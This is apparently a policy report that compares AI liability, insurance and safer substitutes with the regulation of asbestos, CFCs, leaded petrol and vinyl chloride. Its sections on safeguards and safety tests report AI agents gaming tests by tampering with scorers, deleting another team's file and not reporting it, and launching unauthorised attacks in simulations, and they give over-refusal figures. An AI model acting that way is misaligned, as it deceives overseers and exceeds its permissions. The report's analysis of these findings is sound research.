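In 1998, a Supreme Court decision made it harder to charge a parent company for its subsidiary's clean-up costs. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel, found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5–9% after the decision, apparently because the companies spent less on pollution control. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins had found in 1990 that companies in hazardous industries seemed to be moving dangerous work into small firms with few assets to lose in a lawsuit.

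The best evidence on insurance comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan stopped using a state fund to pay for leaks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that this reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for old and badly built tanks. Leaking tanks are common, though, so insurers had plenty of data for setting prices, and they have much less for AI.

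### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Borel sued after more than three decades of exposure, whereas the first prominent lawsuit linking a chatbot to a death came within months of that death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She also sued Google, which had a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

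In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the chatbot as a product (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). That opened the way to strict liability, but the ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered several families' lawsuits, and the filings contained no admission of liability and no public terms (Fortune, 2026). Other developers therefore did not learn how a jury would have decided or how much the settlement cost the companies.

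Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits and serious trouble earning revenue, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Anyone with an unpaid claim must now compete with the company's other creditors.

The main test of liability for AI harm is now in California. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The chat history shows exactly what Raine was exposed to, which almost no chemical victim could prove, but it cannot establish what he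 would have done without the chatbot.

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 such lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The court's order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's among them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as a shift from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. By December there were 33 lawsuits in the group, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families reply that it is a defective product because the company designed it to encourage emotional intimacy.

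*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments have also sued the company, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. This approach may avoid the hardest problem in the families' cases, since a state can usually challenge a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular death.

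### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits, but the timing is stronger evidence for OpenAI than for Character.AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces new safety features almost immediately |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls within a month |
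| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs the law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

In a September 2025 inquiry, the FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to explain how they tested their chatbots and limited harm to children. The FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law in these orders.

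OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raine lawsuit and before the FTC opened its inquiry, so the lawsuit and the publicity around it are the most likely causes. Character.AI's age limit came a year after Garcia sued but only weeks after the inquiry and the new law, so any of the three could have prompted it.

The changes may also have been too weak. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states say in their complaints that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, died in April 2026, months after the parental controls appeared. His family alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

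AI developers face a dilemma similar to Monsanto's. A 1974 California decision lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use later safety improvements as evidence of a defect. A developer that fixes its chatbot may therefore strengthen the families' case, but leaving it unfixed would invite further claims.

Courts can also act quickly when a danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

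### Insurers are excluding AI

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

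The insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute", Jones Day (2026) reports. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026, when no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. The number of records does not show how many customers have lost cover, which a lawyer who spoke to Jergler expected to become clearer only as policies came up for renewal.

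Insurers moved to exclude AI risks earlier than they did asbestos, which they commonly excluded only in the mid-1980s, when the claims were already enormous. In October 2026, John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" for AI. He warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. It is already unclear whether existing policies cover losses from an AI agent that misuses access its owner gave it.

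Excluding AI from insurance policies encourages safety less than pricing the risk does. An insurer that covers AI can offer a discount for good monitoring, as Michigan's insurers did for better fuel tanks, but one that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how it is used. Many businesses losing cover also cannot change the model, because they only use it. They could press developers for safer products or for a promise to cover losses, but a small building firm has little bargaining power against OpenAI. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

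### Proposals to strengthen liability

The European Union has gone furthest. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. People whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to claim, instead of the usual ten. The directive thus addresses latency and causation directly, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

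In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let victims and governments sue AI developers in federal court. It would also define AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. American nuclear power offers a model. Each plant's operator must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The pool gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law also caps the operators' liability. And if insurers refused to cover frontier AI developers, requiring insurance would amount to a ban.

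### Harms that courts can and cannot trace

The harms from AI differ greatly in how well they suit a lawsuit.

| Harm | Likely plaintiff | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a company's systems | The company | Damages may be small |
| A user dies after long conversations with a chatbot | The family | Proving that the chatbot made the difference |
| A criminal plans an attack with a chatbot | The victims | Proving that the developer should have foreseen it |
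| A hiring system ranks many applicants slightly too low | Often nobody | Applicants don't know it happened |
| A catastrophe | Perhaps nobody | Damages exceed the developer's assets |

The developer's records help with the first three if the model runs on the developer's servers, but they are of no use when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

The third harm is already before a court. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The two sides also dispute whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

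For diffuse harm such as biased ranking, Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* suggests borrowing legal tools from lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Legislators can presume causation for people with a certain exposure, or make the company prove its product was not responsible. Both still depend on knowing who was exposed.

Liability is weakest as a safeguard against catastrophe. Courts normally require plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent a disaster. After a disaster, there might be no solvent company to sue.

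### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI failure causes modest harm but reveals a flaw that could have caused a catastrophe. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The added damages would reflect the larger disaster that the developer risked and could never have paid for. Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

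The plan depends heavily on smaller accidents that serve as warnings. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion expects to pay at most $50 million of it. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the same flaw first causes a $10 million accident. To make up the difference, a court would have to award about $100 billion in punitive damages for that accident. If the chance of an early accident were only 1 in 100, the award would have to be about $1 trillion, twice what the developer is worth.

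Such awards would be hard to reconcile with American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would remove that condition. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the first award above is 10,000 times. The Court has also let juries consider potential harm, which could justify somewhat larger awards, but a statute would be a much safer legal basis for them.

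A jury would also need a probability of catastrophe, which AI researchers cannot agree on. In 2023, the economist Robin Hanson proposed multiplying damages for each warning sign that contributed to the accident, such as deception by the system or resistance to its owner's control. A court could check for these signs without estimating the chance of extinction, although legislators would still have to choose the multiplier.

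Insurance would not help much. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the set of ISO forms that introduced the AI exclusions also included an exclusion for punitive damages. California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Weil's plan would therefore need a special insurance market created by law.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes nearly the opposite in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that met the standards of a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball considers courts a slow and unpredictable way to make rules for a new technology. The asbestos litigation supports his view that courts are slow, but his plan depends on good safety standards, which evaluators are still working out. The plan would also prevent some of the lawsuits that make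 internal documents public.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 resemble the near misses Weil had in mind, since they did limited damage but the same failing could do far more in a stronger model. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to testing Weil's idea. According to Bernard and Hendrix, it includes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents.

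## Substitutes and the cost of switching

When governments agreed in September 1987 to halve CFC use, chemists already knew which molecules might replace CFCs, but companies had turned very few into products that refrigerator makers could buy. The companies did most of that work after the treaty. Safer alternatives to some AI models are already on sale, but they reduce only some of the hazards.

### Did the treaty or the substitutes come first?

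Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the Montreal Protocol moved industry in directions it had "considered impossible" two years earlier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, however, argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had already started moving to safe alternatives, so the treaty was largely in their interest. If Sunstein is right, governments can do little until industry finds a substitute, but Benedick's account suggests that a government that waits for one may wait indefinitely.

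Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules. Scientists and industry experts had named the molecules as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few of the 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles found dated from before 1987, and the yearly number of patents was flat until then. Both counts rose steeply afterwards.

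A rise alone proves little, because chemical research in general may have been growing. Dugoua therefore needed a control group, and drew it from the official American list of hazardous air pollutants. These chemicals have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua picked the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987, and calculated

*effect* = (change in CFC substitutes) − (change in control chemicals).

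Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Dugoua also used synthetic control, which treats the 14 molecules as one and compares them with a weighted blend of other chemicals that matched their earlier record.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | Rise | Extra articles a year, 1988–95 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 294 | almost 400% | 182 | 576% |
| Synthetic control | 84 | 135% | 49 | 177% |

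The paper's introduction rounds the rise in articles to 500%. The larger patent estimates partly reflect double counting, since the difference-in-differences method counts a patent once for every molecule it mentions. Correcting for the average overlap would cut the 294 extra patents to about 160, still nearly twice the synthetic-control figure. The larger estimates also leave out years in which no document mentioned a given molecule. Including those years lowers the increase from 21 patents per molecule a year to about 17. The safest conclusion is that patenting at least doubled.

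An earlier draft, Dugoua (2021), gives the same headline estimates. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the paper three days after the date on the 2023 manuscript, so the accepted version probably had these figures too. The abstract of the published version, Dugoua (2025), states the same conclusion but gives no percentages.

The whole increase cannot be attributed to the treaty's signing, because the estimates also include the effects of the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 and of the American law that put them into practice. In March 1988, six months after the signing, scientists blamed CFCs for the ozone hole. Dugoua checked whether consumer concern was the real cause of the increase, and found that patents also rose sharply for most of the six molecules with purely industrial uses. But the 1988 finding may have convinced companies that tougher rules were coming, and that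 effect cannot be separated from the treaty's in the patent counts.

### A known molecule and a usable product

DuPont's early research is the best evidence for Sunstein's side. Pielke recounts that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its CFC Freon in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the treaty, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. The head of its Freon division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

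Around 1981, manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. With little sign of regulation, they saw no reason to continue their research and stopped. Patents mentioning the substitute HFC-134a averaged one a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990.

Chemists had known most of the candidate molecules for decades, at least on paper. To sell one as a refrigerant, a company also needed a cheap way to make it in bulk, years of toxicity tests, and equipment that worked with it. HFC-134a, for example, does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated CFC compressors, so engineers had to develop new lubricants. Among patents mentioning the 14 molecules, lubricant patents were rare or absent before 1987 and became common afterwards.

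Dugoua found only a gradual rise in monthly patent filings after the treaty was signed. If companies had already finished developing substitutes in secret, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. DuPont and its rival Allied did file several influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But 87% of the companies that patented CFC substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and they filed 43% of the patents.

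The evidence therefore favours Benedick for refrigeration and Sunstein for spray cans, which could use pumps or other propellants. DuPont's early work still mattered because it gave negotiators reason to think a replacement was possible. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which many people thought regulation impossible without at least the promise of substitutes.

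### A modest limit that became a ban

Diplomats tried to agree on a full ban on CFCs in 1987 and failed. Halving CFC use was much easier, since companies could make much of that cut by recycling the gases and wasting less. Going further looked very expensive. One 1983 estimate was that merely holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500–1,000%.

In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought the date forward to 1996. American production and consumption almost stopped that year, according to the trade site Refindustry.

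This sequence is awkward for a well-known theory. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that countries join environmental treaties in large numbers only when the costs are low, in which case they would have done most of the work anyway. Dugoua replies that the costs depend on what companies have already had to do. The 2021 draft expresses this as

*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *r*)^*q*ₜ₋₁

where *c* is the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions, *q* is the amount cut in a period, and *r* is the rate at which companies learn. If the cost starts at $100, *r* is 5% and companies cut 10 units in the first period, the next unit costs about $60. A ban that was unaffordable in 1987 could thus become affordable a few years later.

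But the limit has to require something new. The American ban on CFC spray cans in 1978 was binding, but patents on the 14 molecules stayed flat for the next nine years because companies could comply with products they already had. Companies also have to expect the rule to last and to apply to their competitors. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions helped convince them of both.

### Lead credits and refineries

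Replacing leaded petrol required less invention. Catalytic converters created a market for unleaded petrol in the 1970s, but refineries needed another way to prevent engine knock. They could use decades-old processes such as isomerisation, which rearranges petrol molecules so that they resist knocking. The obstacle was therefore the cost of new equipment, which varied between refineries.

The EPA used this difference by letting refineries trade lead credits from late 1982. Under the limit of 1.10 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 10 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.90 grams in each could sell credits for 2 million grams. A refinery with older equipment could buy them and use 1.30 grams per gallon in the same volume, and the two together would use no more lead than if both had met the limit.

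In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save credits for later, just before it cut the lead limit to 0.50 grams per gallon that July and 0.10 grams in January 1986. Companies that acted early could use or sell their saved credits until the end of 1987. The EPA estimated that letting refiners save credits cut their costs by about 20%. It put the cost of the 0.10-gram limit at roughly $600 million in 1986, well under a cent per gallon of petrol sold in the country.

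In a 2003 study of 378 refineries, the economists Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that stricter lead limits led more refineries to install isomerisation equipment, and that trading concentrated the investment in those that could reduce lead cheaply. As with CFCs, the limit became much stricter after companies had begun to comply. But the lead limits spread existing technology, whereas the CFC treaty also led companies to develop new products.

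### When the replacement is harmful too

CFCs were themselves a replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research on leaded petrol, developed them around 1930. They solved that problem but created a worse one, which makes them an early case of regrettable substitution.

The compounds that replaced CFCs repeated the pattern more mildly. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments added them to the substances that the Montreal Protocol controls (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). Over a century, HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. CFC-12, which it replaced in cars, warms it roughly 10,000 times as much, so the switch was still an improvement.

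The alternatives to HFCs raised similar doubts. According to the climate policy organisation C2ES (2015), delegates asked whether enough would be available at reasonable prices, and whether a few patent holders could restrict access. Many new cars now use the refrigerant HFO-1234yf, which has very little effect on the climate. But it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, a highly persistent PFAS, and the EU's proposed PFAS restriction covers the refrigerant.

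The problems with replacing bisphenol A were more predictable. As evidence grew that it disrupted hormones, manufacturers of plastics and till receipts switched to close relatives such as bisphenol S and bisphenol F. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of these two substitutes in 2015 and found hormonal effects similar to those of bisphenol A. In 2023 the EU listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern.

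When a rule restricts only one molecule, companies have a reason to switch to the most similar one it doesn't cover. The EU tried to prevent this in its 2024 rule on food packaging, which covers other hazardous bisphenols along with BPA. Grouping similar chemicals would not have stopped the switch from CFCs to HFCs, because the concern with HFCs was global warming rather than ozone depletion. To catch a different kind of harm, someone has to test the replacement for more than the problem found in the original.

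### What could replace a frontier model

A refrigerant serves one purpose, but people use the same AI model to write software, summarise contracts and talk about their marriages. Any definition of a substitute for an AI model therefore has to specify the need it meets and the harm it reduces.

| Substitute | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A better-behaved model of similar ability | How often the model cheats or exceeds its instructions | It may be just as useful to a criminal |
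| A narrower system | What the model can do at all | Users need a separate system for each task |
| A different design | Whether the model pursues goals | It may be unable to do the work people want |
| The same model with added safeguards | What users can get from it | Costs in computing, refusals and delay |

Narrower systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had set software for finding safe medicines to favor high toxicity instead of low. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

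Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the best-known alternative design, "Scientist AI", in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain what it observed, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could also supervise an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

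Many customers pay for agents because agents can act. Someone could also connect Scientist AI to software that carried out its recommendations, which would restore much of the risk. In 2025 the design was roughly where HFC-134a had been in 1976, a plausible candidate with most of the engineering still to be done.

### What AI safeguards cost

The cost of adding safeguards to an existing model is easier to measure. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass its model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. It published the costs of that version and, a year later, those of a new one.

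| Anthropic's filters | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% |

The cost of Anthropic's filters fell by more than 90% in a year, even though no law required them when the company developed them. Even the first version was cheap compared with early CFC substitutes, which manufacturers expected to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. But the filters mainly address weapons of mass destruction, and no similar figures exist for preventing loss of control over AI.

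Training a model to behave well can take very little computing. In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant that followed instructions, using about 1.6% as much computing as it had taken to train GPT-3. People also preferred the result to GPT-3, so this safeguard improved the product.

Refusals can cost a developer more, because a customer whose harmless question is refused has a good reason to switch to a less careful competitor. In 2023 a team led by Paul Röttger gave several models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright.

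Delay is probably the largest burden that safeguards place on developers. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Some of that work made the model more useful, so safety accounts for only part of the wait. But METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a developer that waits seven months while its competitors don't falls one doubling behind. A rule that made every developer wait would remove much of this disadvantage, just as the Montreal Protocol spared CFC makers from being undercut by competitors that had not switched.

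### Do safer models already exist?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with reports on 78 models. One test covers 20 of these models and measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

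| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Substitutes that show this fault less often clearly exist, and they are among the most capable models on sale, so a business can switch from Grok 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra without accepting weaker performance. Anthropic's rate of this fault fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions of the same product line. The exact ranking is less certain because each score comes from a limited number of runs. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

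A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in web pages and documents. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 2.9%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 24 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that hosts the model can close the account before then, but a person running an open-weight model at home has no account to close.

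The count also depends on recognising cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect whether an agent uses them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimums. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so a low cheating score may overstate how well they behave in actual use.

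Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came first. None of this shows that the results are biased, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model. But it keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

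Governments could use such scores to set an initial limit, as they did with CFCs, and lower it as models improved. A maximum of 20%, for example, would exclude Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none of the Gemini 4 models. However, developers might train their models to pass the test without making them more honest elsewhere. CFC makers had no equivalent way around a limit, because a tonne of CFC does the same damage regardless of who measures it.

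### When the hazard is what people pay for

Hardly anyone wants an agent that cheats, but many people want one that can find security flaws. Companies use that ability to fix their own software, and criminals can use it to break into other people's. A model without it would be safer but less useful to defenders.

For example, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least, on the hardest simulated company network it had built. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the newer model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup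 error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than of what a customer could do with the public version.

More capable models can also behave worse. In September the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in simulated security exercises. With its safeguards off, the model launched unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

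Chatbot users may value warmth most. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model felt cold, and the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. GPT-4o was also the model in several of the lawsuits over users' deaths. A less intimate substitute is easy to build, but some of the users most attached to the old model will not accept it.

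Chemists faced a version of this problem with CFCs, whose stability made them safe in a kitchen but also let them reach the ozone layer. Refrigerators only needed the gas to stay intact inside the machine, so chemists could replace some of the chlorine with hydrogen, producing compounds that mostly break down lower in the atmosphere. Nobody has found a similar change that would let an AI model discover a security flaw for a system's owner but not for an attacker, since both can make the same request.

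Developers can instead control who gets the ability. The United States does this with its most hazardous pesticides, allowing only certified applicators and people working under them to use them. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a comparable arrangement that gives vetted security professionals fewer restrictions than ordinary users. Honest users lose some time and privacy under such a scheme, and it protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

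## Disasters and governments that act first

The United States limited vinyl chloride in workplace air 73 days after a manufacturer disclosed that workers had died of a rare cancer. Japan's government took twelve years from the first official cases of mercury poisoning at Minamata to admit the cause. A disaster can therefore shorten a regulatory lag greatly or hardly at all. A government that acts early can also shorten the lag in other countries, but usually only if it has some power over them.

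### Vinyl chloride: what the companies knew

In 1954 the American chemical industry's trade association set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. By 1961 company toxicologists were privately recommending no more than 50 ppm, according to *Vinyl chloride* by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues. The 1970 report of tumours in rats did not settle whether lower exposures were dangerous, because those rats had breathed 30,000 ppm. The Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni, whose work European manufacturers partly funded, then found cancers at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for American workers.

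European and American companies discussed Maltoni's results in Washington on 14 November 1972, under an agreement to keep them secret. An executive of the British company ICI refused to start the meeting until everyone had cleared the tables of notepaper. Two months later NIOSH, the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, ordered companies to submit everything they knew about the gas. When industry representatives met NIOSH in July 1973, they mentioned the tumours at 30,000 ppm but not the ones at 250 ppm. Maltoni had described his findings at a conference in Bologna that April, but no regulator seems to have noticed.

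The companies did think about who could sue them. A March 1973 Allied Chemical memo, published by PBS, advised considering withdrawal from the market for vinyl chloride as a spray-can propellant, because the market was small and the potential liability great. Another memo noted that compensation laws capped what a company owed its own workers, whereas selling the propellant meant "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population".

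The US Food and Drug Administration acted before anyone disclosed a death from vinyl chloride. In May 1973 it used a 1958 law against food additives that cause cancer in animals to suspend its approval of PVC bottles for alcoholic drinks. Counting that narrow measure as the first binding rule would cut vinyl chloride's lag from four years to three.

### The deaths in Louisville

On 22 January 1974 B.F. Goodrich told the government that three workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. John Creech, a company physician, had found a fourth death. This cancer killed about two dozen Americans a year. If the plant had 500 workers, about 0.0003 such deaths would be expected there in six years at the national rate, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

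| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January 1974 | Goodrich discloses the deaths |
| 15 February 1974 | Maltoni presents his results at a hearing held by OSHA, the workplace safety agency |
| 5 April 1974 | OSHA sets an emergency limit of 50 ppm |
| May 1974 | Maltoni reports cancers in rats at 50 ppm |
| October 1974 | OSHA sets a permanent limit of 1 ppm |
| January 1975 | A federal appeals court rejects the industry's challenge |
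| 1 April 1975 | The 1 ppm limit takes effect |

In *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, Falk and Steenland (1998) credit Goodrich's announcement with a dramatic effect on the whole field of occupational health. But OSHA could respond so quickly because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency limits without the usual procedure, and required a permanent rule within six months of each one. Maltoni's experiments had also already produced the same rare cancer in animals.

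The industry had warned that a strict limit could cost up to $90 billion and eliminate up to 2 million jobs. OSHA's own consultant expected it to cost about $1 billion. In a 1995 review, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, put actual spending at $228–278 million. The main industries complied fully within 18 months. A new process that nobody had foreseen when OSHA wrote the rule helped them by stripping leftover gas out of the plastic.

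Predictions are not always so far off. OTA found that hospitals spent slightly more than OSHA expected on controlling ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas. Low spending can also mean that companies ignored a rule. Lead smelters spent much less than predicted, but most of them still exceeded even the old limit in the 1990s. Vinyl chloride is better evidence of an exaggerated forecast because the factories met the limit.

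In 1964 Creech had found an earlier disease at Goodrich. Four workers had acroosteolysis, a very painful condition in which the finger bones dissolve. Goodrich brought in Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist from the leaded petrol dispute, who called it an "entirely new" occupational disease. The company's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible". By 1966 manufacturers knew that the disease affected about 1% of PVC plant workers and 6% of those who cleaned the vats.

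Goodrich researchers published 31 cases of finger damage in 1967. Creech later testified that an early draft had named vinyl chloride as the cause but the final version had not. In 1969, the trade association's health committee refused to accept a report it had commissioned until the report described the cause as unknown. No binding exposure limit followed. The response in 1974 was different, which may be partly because cancer deaths are more alarming than damaged fingers. But by then there was also an agency with emergency powers, and this time the company told it about the deaths.

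### Minamata: why visible poisoning was not enough

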